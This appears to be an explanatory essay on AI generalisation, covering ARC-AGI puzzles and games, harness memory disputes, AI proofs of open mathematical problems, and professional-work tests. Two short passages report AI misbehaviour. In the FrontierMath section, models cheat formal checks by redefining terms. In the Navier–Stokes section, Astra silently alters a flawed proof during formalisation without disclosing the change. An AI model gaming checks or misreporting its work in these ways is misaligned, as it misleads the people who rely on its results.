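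Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on the shortest possible program for each task, and no general method can find that program. The ARC tests approximate the formula by assuming only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another, and by giving the player very little practice.

### Solving a grid puzzle

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use grids of up to 30 × 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

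Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style. The first input has a blue shape of four cells on the left and a red shape of two cells on the right, both floating on a black background. In the output, the red shape is gone and the blue one has dropped to the bottom row. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left-hand shape or the largest shape. The second input has a blue shape of two cells on the left and a green shape of five on the right. Only the green one appears in the output, again at the bottom, so the rule must be to keep the largest shape. The test input has a yellow shape of six cells, a blue one of three and a single red cell. The answer is a black grid with the yellow shape at the bottom, in its original columns.

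People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version of the test. Each puzzle has a new rule, but Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. Many of the evaluation puzzles are therefore closer to new combinations of known concepts than to completely new rules.

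### What raised the scores on grid puzzles

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by program search. The software combined hand-written operations, such as rotating or filling a shape, until it found a sequence that reproduced all the examples. This quickly becomes impractical for longer programs, because 100 operations can form a million sequences of three steps and 10 billion of five. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024.

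Search can do better when something guides it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that looks for the simplest rule that fits the examples. They report that it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

The next big improvement came from test-time training, which means adjusting a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. In the 2024 competition, one system that used it scored 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, came next. A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits reasoning models with the first real ability to handle new puzzles, and adds that language models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1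 in March 2026.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) introduced *ARC-AGI-2*, whose puzzles require applying several rules at once or rules that depend on context. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 percent and Claude 3.7 scored zero, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent that May. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent.

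Spending more computation on each puzzle was part of the reason. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize reports that the winning competition entry scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20, and a system from the company Poetiq scored 54 percent at about $30. Poetiq's system used a refinement loop, in which a model writes a solution, tests it and revises it based on the result. These are different systems, so we can't infer how much any one would gain from a bigger budget.

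Practice on similar puzzles also helped, and it raises more doubts about what the scores mean. The team from Nvidia that won the 2025 competition trained a small model on puzzles it had generated. Larger developers can do this on a huge scale:

1. They ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. They train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
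4. They repeat the process, potentially for millions of puzzles.

The foundation believes that the leading models became overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in roughly this way, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had received the grids as plain numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

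Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with just 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore come from practice with the format, without broad knowledge or an ability to learn other kinds of rules. Sol's 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to explain by practice, but outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles it had trained on.

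### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A player might press a key and see a square move, push it against a coloured patch, notice that a shape elsewhere has rotated, and guess that it has to match another shape. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

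The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games have harder and deliberately different mechanics.

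ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two people completed every level on their first attempt. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score for a completed level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A system that takes fewer actions than the median gets a small, capped bonus. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25 percent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Exploring counts as well as carrying out the solution, so the score penalises a system that tries everything.

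Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15 = 10 percent for that game. A system that completes only the first level, as efficiently as people do, scores about 7 percent. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50 percent, so it made little progress in most games.

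Scores then rose quickly. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores in this table come from private games and use ARC Prize's standard setup.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% |
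| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect on grid puzzles but did very poorly in grid games. Some of this difference came from how ARC Prize ran the games, so the two results are not clear evidence of a failure of transfer.

### The dispute over memory

A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it each grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 40 grids would reach that limit.

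OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. Sol kept its earlier reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it (compaction) instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The software doesn't account for the whole gap between Sol and humans, though, because OpenAI estimated from official game records that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

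ARC Prize used a plain harness because, in earlier tests, a harness designed by people who had seen some of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0.0 percent on another. The successes depended on strategies the designers had supplied. Keeping a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no information about the games.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

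| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the first figure comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8 percent.

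The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. It measures how well a model learns when it has to write down everything it will need later. The Provider Adapter figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. It is also closer to how companies run these models in their products.

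Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. A likely reason is that the model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, while its hidden reasoning doesn't. With hidden reasoning switched off, Astra probably did more of its thinking in the reply and could use that thinking on later turns. If so, the 96.7 percent in the last row doesn't show that Astra can solve the games without working anything out.

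Other companies have claimed larger effects from their own harnesses. Strands Agents reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5. Agno reports that Sol, without notes from earlier runs, completed 180 of the 183 public levels. Nobody has independently verified either result, and Agno warns that the private games are harder. One entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games predicted scores on the private ones poorly.

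### Trials and costs

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, but now says this was wrong for the best models. Once these models work out a game's mechanics, they usually carry out the solution about as efficiently as people do.

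Earlier systems needed far more trials. In a 2025 preview competition, each program could take ten steps a second for eight hours, divided among three private games. That allowed 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winner used a network that learned which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58 percent. People often need fewer than 50 actions to complete a level.

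Astra's low number of actions is strong evidence of sample efficiency within a game, but some qualifications matter:

- The human players were ordinary members of the public, and ARC Prize paid them a bonus for each game they solved, not for saving actions. Practised puzzle players who were trying to use few moves would probably set a harder standard.
- Thinking is free. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score counts only actions in the game, however much computation a system does between them. A person could also plan every move for ten minutes, but most people would rather press a key and see what happens.
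- The score ignores what happened before the game. Chollet's formula also counts relevant prior knowledge and practice, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice at similar games Astra had.

Astra also cost far more than the human players. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. A person who solved a game at the first attempt cost about $18, roughly a nineteenth as much as Astra. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, although a fairer comparison for that figure would be Astra's own electricity use, not OpenAI's prices.

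The input format may put models at some disadvantage, because people see a coloured picture while the models in OpenAI's experiment received each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 is limited mainly by perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly solved a game from the same text once it had the right hand-written strategy. The text was therefore good enough for one game, though it could still have made others harder.

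### General learning or preparation for a format

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* makes a stronger version of Marcus's claim. He describes a trained network as a static database of patterns and small programs, and a prompt as a way to retrieve a suitable one. He says the model is "helpless" on any problem without a direct equivalent in its training data, however simple the problem is. He writes that models 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than those of 2017 had made no progress on this, because the limitation comes from fitting curves to data. In March 2025, ARC Prize similarly said that its puzzles reveal gaps that scaling up doesn't close.

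Chollet has since put more emphasis on what happens after training. According to The Decoder, he argues that the era of simply scaling up models is over and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems as they arise. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, whose test he designed, accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data, but argues that they do so only where they have enough knowledge of the domain and developers can check answers automatically. It argues that people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in this way.

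Progress since 2024 supports part of Chollet's view. Scores on his puzzles stayed low through years of ordinary scaling and rose when models began to reason or train on each new puzzle. But these systems are still neural networks fitted to data, and developers taught them to reason by training them further. If such a network can learn to construct a solution it hasn't stored, the limitation isn't inherent to curve fitting.

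Whether Astra's results show that it can learn unfamiliar rules depends on how similar its training was to the test. The private games differ from the public ones, and recalling the solution to one game won't solve another with unrelated mechanics. ARC Prize also published some of Astra's notes, which use a compact notation that Astra invented for each game. In one game, Astra recorded the lengths of coloured bars and planned to extend one to 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. This looks much more like building a model of the rules than remembering a solution.

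But OpenAI's developers had known the format since the preview came out in July 2025. They could have trained Astra on thousands of invented grid games, which would have taught it to test each key, look for changes and guess what counts as winning. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect the training data. ARC Prize also announced in November 2025 that five AI laboratories sponsor the test, though it appointed an academic panel to audit how it verifies scores.

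Even if OpenAI did this, Astra still had to discover the particular rules of each private game, and it needed fewer actions than most people. This is strong evidence that models aren't helpless when their training data has no direct equivalent of a task. But the result doesn't show that Astra could learn an unfamiliar kind of task as quickly. Being able to learn small grid games might not even help with strange chess positions, where earlier models often made illegal moves. Astra also keeps what it learns about a game in its notes and saved reasoning, so it doesn't gain lasting skill from experience the way an employee does.

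The first scores on a new format are probably the most informative, because developers haven't had time to prepare. The leading models started near zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, although the harness held some of them back on ARC-AGI-3. If Astra or its successors start much higher on the next format, that will be better evidence of general learning than any later score. ARC Prize said in September 2026 that it was considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Case and Danger already call a test of open-ended innovation ARC-AGI-4.

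ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, always respond the same way to the same action, and have a definite goal.

### Video games that a model hasn't seen

Commercial video games are much less restricted. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI systems still can't play unfamiliar ones. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that when a language model is given a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They think people do better because designers fit games to human intuition, and because players have years of experience with objects, space and other people.

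The paper proposes a test in which a system would have to play and win each of the top 100 games on the Steam store or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. The researchers wrote that AI is nowhere near passing it and that nobody is seriously trying.

They also cite an older system, rewarded for curiosity, that needed about four million interactions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of play at 30 interactions a second. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. The system therefore took only about four times as long, but it was learning a single game from scratch, while a person can use what they learn in the next game.

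Success at a famous game wouldn't refute Togelius's claim. In a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, pointed out that models' training data includes a great deal about Pokémon, so we can't tell whether a model that plays it well is learning or remembering. Even with that training data, Claude once spent three days stuck in one of the game's cities. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's announcement that Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed.

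OpenAI gives one better example. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, showed Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. Sol can't have read guides to the finished game, but the game is a sequel to one that players have discussed at length and that Sol had already beaten. The cards also explain in writing what they do. This was a single demonstration, and nobody has reported how often Sol fails.

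"Almost certain failure" is out of date as a general statement, because Astra completed nearly all of 55 private games that were new to it. Togelius could reply that those games take a person a few minutes, wait for the player's next move and leave out the cultural knowledge that commercial games rely on. DeepMind's SIMA 2, which Popular Science also describes, combines a game-playing agent with the reasoning of a Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it wasn't trained on. Togelius and his colleagues think such systems still have a long way to go. Nobody seems to have tried the proposed test with Astra or another recent model, and playing 100 games that each last for hours would be expensive at $342 for a puzzle that lasts a few minutes.

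## Unsolved problems in mathematics

An open problem in mathematics has no recorded solution, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, whose designers know how to solve it. A system that solves an open problem therefore can't have copied the solution. This makes open problems the most direct test of the claim that models only recombine what they have seen, provided that the problems really are open.

GPT-5 searched the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that were listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, had claimed in October 2025 that the model solved them itself (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The ten are among the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. Bloom had listed them as open because he knew of no solution. The search was useful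 because a specialist had missed the papers, but it was a success at finding rare facts rather than at discovery.

Bloom has been much more impressed by later results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 paper with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI, he describes three AI solutions as a watershed. One disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Mathematicians had published many papers on all three problems. Bloom adds that many of the other Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

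### Searching with a proof checker

An open problem has no known answer to compare a system's answer with, so researchers need another way to check it. Many use Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean file contains an exact statement of a theorem and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid.

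Repeated attempts are very valuable when a reliable checker can identify a correct proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt therefore has a 99 percent chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts.

Developers can also use the checker as the grader in reinforcement learning, with a score of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. As the model improves, it solves some problems it couldn't before, and those proofs give it new examples to learn from.

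DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned in this way. The method can teach a model proofs that no person has written. But the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same score.

Formal proofs can also be hard to write. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model may therefore find a correct proof and still fail to write it in Lean.

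### A proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, and the proof is short enough to show what the system added. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices.

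With *k* = 4, this means that any graph with more edges than vertices contains both four-vertex trees, a path and a star with three arms. The bound can't be lower, because a set of separate triangles has equal numbers of edges and vertices but no connected piece with four vertices.

Mathematicians already knew that twice as many edges are enough. Suppose a graph has more than (*k* − 2)*n* edges, and we repeatedly delete any vertex with at most *k* − 2 neighbours. Each deletion removes at most *k* − 2 edges, so part of the graph must remain. Every remaining vertex has at least *k* − 1 neighbours, which is enough to build any tree with *k* vertices one vertex at a time. Mathematicians had also proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

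Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the vertices in some order, *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *vₙ*. Count all pairs of an ordering and a position *j* such that *vⱼ* is a neighbour of *v*₁. Each vertex comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings, and the vertices have 2*m* neighbours in total, where *m* is the number of edges. There are therefore 2*m*(*n* − 1)! pairs.
2. Choose a tree *T* with *k* vertices and call one of them its root. Let *C*(*T*) be the number of pairs in which the vertices from *v*₁ to *vⱼ* contain a copy of *T* with its root at *v*₁. An argument by induction shows that the total number of pairs is at most *C*(*T*) + (*k* − 2)*n*!.
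3. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, then *C*(*T*) = 0, so 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain *T*.

The new part is the inequality in step 2. It's easy to see for a star with its root at the centre, because at most *k* − 2 neighbours of *v*₁ can appear in an ordering before there are enough for the star. For other trees, some orderings exceed this limit, so the proof has to show that the average over all orderings doesn't. Counting in two ways and induction are standard tools, but for more than 60 years nobody had found a quantity that made them work here.

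Software checked that the Lean proof was valid and that it proved the right statement. Bloom also studied the argument, which he calls "surprisingly short and elegant", and wrote an informal explanation. He regards such explanations as placeholders until experts write a full paper. It is possible that an earlier proof was overlooked, as happened in October 2025, but this is unlikely for such a well-known conjecture.

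### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of AI solutions rarely reveal how often the systems failed. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems but hadn't disclosed how many.

Epoch AI therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. For its FrontierMath Erdős test, published in September 2026, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, without human help or internet access, and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

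A model succeeded only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. Models can cheat, for instance by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The checking software, Comparator, guards against this by comparing the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, then rechecking the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five.

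| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If every subset of *n* positive whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n*? | No | 2 of 4 |
| #74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours however close its finite parts are to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | Must the number of primes that divide the pairwise sums of *n* numbers grow faster than log *n*? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
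| #548 | Is the Erdős–Sós conjecture true? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | Can the largest number of edges in a graph that avoids some fixed two-colourable graph grow as *n*^*α* for every rational *α* from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Astra's answers to #1 and #74 were the opposite of what Erdős had suspected. Astra also found what seem to be three distinct proofs of #126.

All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. At the main test's 3 percent success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution costs about $10,000, which is modest for an important result. But more attempts helped with only some of the problems. Astra solved #74 every time, while 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. Whether Astra solves a problem therefore seems to depend more on the problem than on luck, although a much larger budget might change this.

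Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems on the list, counted 17 solved by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release. These solutions don't measure how well a model does on a fixed budget, but they show that most of the progress came within two months of the first test.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

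On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. Clay's rules allow such a force, but the result left open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

OpenAI had assigned an unreleased model to all six remaining Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort grew from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000, which exchanged messages as they worked. OpenAI said, in an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the work took 88 hours and that the model produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier-Stokes. Sutskever estimates that a person hears a billion words in a lifetime, so this is roughly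 a hundred lifetimes' worth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version.

Mathematicians generally believe the result but have learned little from it. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it "is not written for humans". In September, Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof.

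The Lean check doesn't show whether the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted that version, although the written proof was still wrong.

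Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between OpenAI's written proof and its Lean code. One step in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. For another step, the Lean code uses a different bound and a substantially different argument from the paper. The team doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, the team's senior member, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

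Credit for the ideas remains disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work, but said in September that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI also said its internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. If the drafts did help, the result would be weaker evidence of discovery, since some of the key ideas might have been in the training data.

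Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. Clay requires a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted, so it can't formally accept this one before late 2028. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and a citation.

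Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but a company representative said that about half of the results had not been fully verified, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The proportions may differ in other fields.

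The release therefore contains many real solutions, including some to Bloom's problems, but 722 is not the number of solutions, because some results have several manuscripts, some are only partial solutions, and some may be wrong or unimportant. OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had attempted, which Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* puts in the thousands. This makes the release more informative than OpenAI's earlier announcements.

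### Correct but not understood

Two larger claims followed on 20 November. Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the distribution of prime numbers strays from its average pattern. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and support its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, but this seems to overlook the certificate. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent sure the proof was right.

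Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he hasn't fully mastered. The result is therefore strong evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, but less so of what a model can do alone.

On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up without any outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the proof.

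Proofs used to convince mathematicians by explaining why a result was true. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Here it is people who have an answer without yet having a model of why it holds. A certified proof is also little evidence of what the system understands, since Lean accepts any valid proof, however the system found it.

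### How far recombination reaches

The Erdős–Sós proof recombines tools that were all familiar. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that human solutions to open problems also often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method may solve a famous problem. They think it's hard to say how new any particular solution is. But if recombination can produce proofs that specialists missed for 60 years, a model's use of it is no longer much reason to expect the model to fail.

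Marcus's argument could still hold in a narrower form, that models succeed only on problems close to ideas they have already seen. Some of the results fit this. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Lean version, although OpenAI had not yet published the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s.

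Witten sees no earlier work that an AI system could build on for the second half of the problem, and he guesses that a solution is far off. If a system solved it soon, the narrower version of Marcus's argument would be much harder to defend.

Other results seem to depart further from earlier work. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Applying a method in an unexpected field is a form of transfer that mathematicians admire in people.

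Human discovery may also be recombination, but people have had to create new concepts too, such as the idea of a graph or the function that Riemann studied. The AI systems worked on problems that people had already stated in terms of such concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them.

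The difference between solving problems and posing them isn't absolute, because solving a hard problem also means finding the right lemmas. Nobody gave Astra the inequality in step 2 of the Erdős–Sós proof, but Astra could check that it was useful because it led to the conjecture. There is no such test for a new concept or question, and mathematicians may need years to find out whether it leads anywhere. So the clearest difference may be how quickly the system gets feedback, rather than the kind of thinking involved.

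### Fields without a proof checker

An AI system's success in mathematics depends heavily on how reliably its answers are checked. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. In 5,000 attempts, it will accept about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9 percent of the time. With no checker, the 5 or so right answers are mixed in with nearly 5,000 wrong ones.

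Many fields lack even this imperfect checker. Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has made the most progress where data are plentiful, feedback is fast, and answers are clearly right or wrong. Cancer research lacks fast feedback because experiments on living systems can take years. A better model might propose better experiments, but their results could still take years. Slow feedback also limits training, since a system that gets one score a year can't learn from millions of attempts.

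It can also be hard to establish what an AI system contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether an enzyme works, but not whether the idea came from Claude or the researchers. That would require comparing Claude's suggestions with what the group had already told it.

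## Paid professional work

Like biology, most paid work has no proof checker. Paid work also tests breadth, because almost every job mixes a few common tasks with many rare ones. For example, an accountant may reconcile the same accounts every week and then spend a day on a client whose records burned in a fire.

Two tests of AI systems on paid work give very different results. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of comparisons in GDPval but on only 4 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

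### Tasks from 44 occupations

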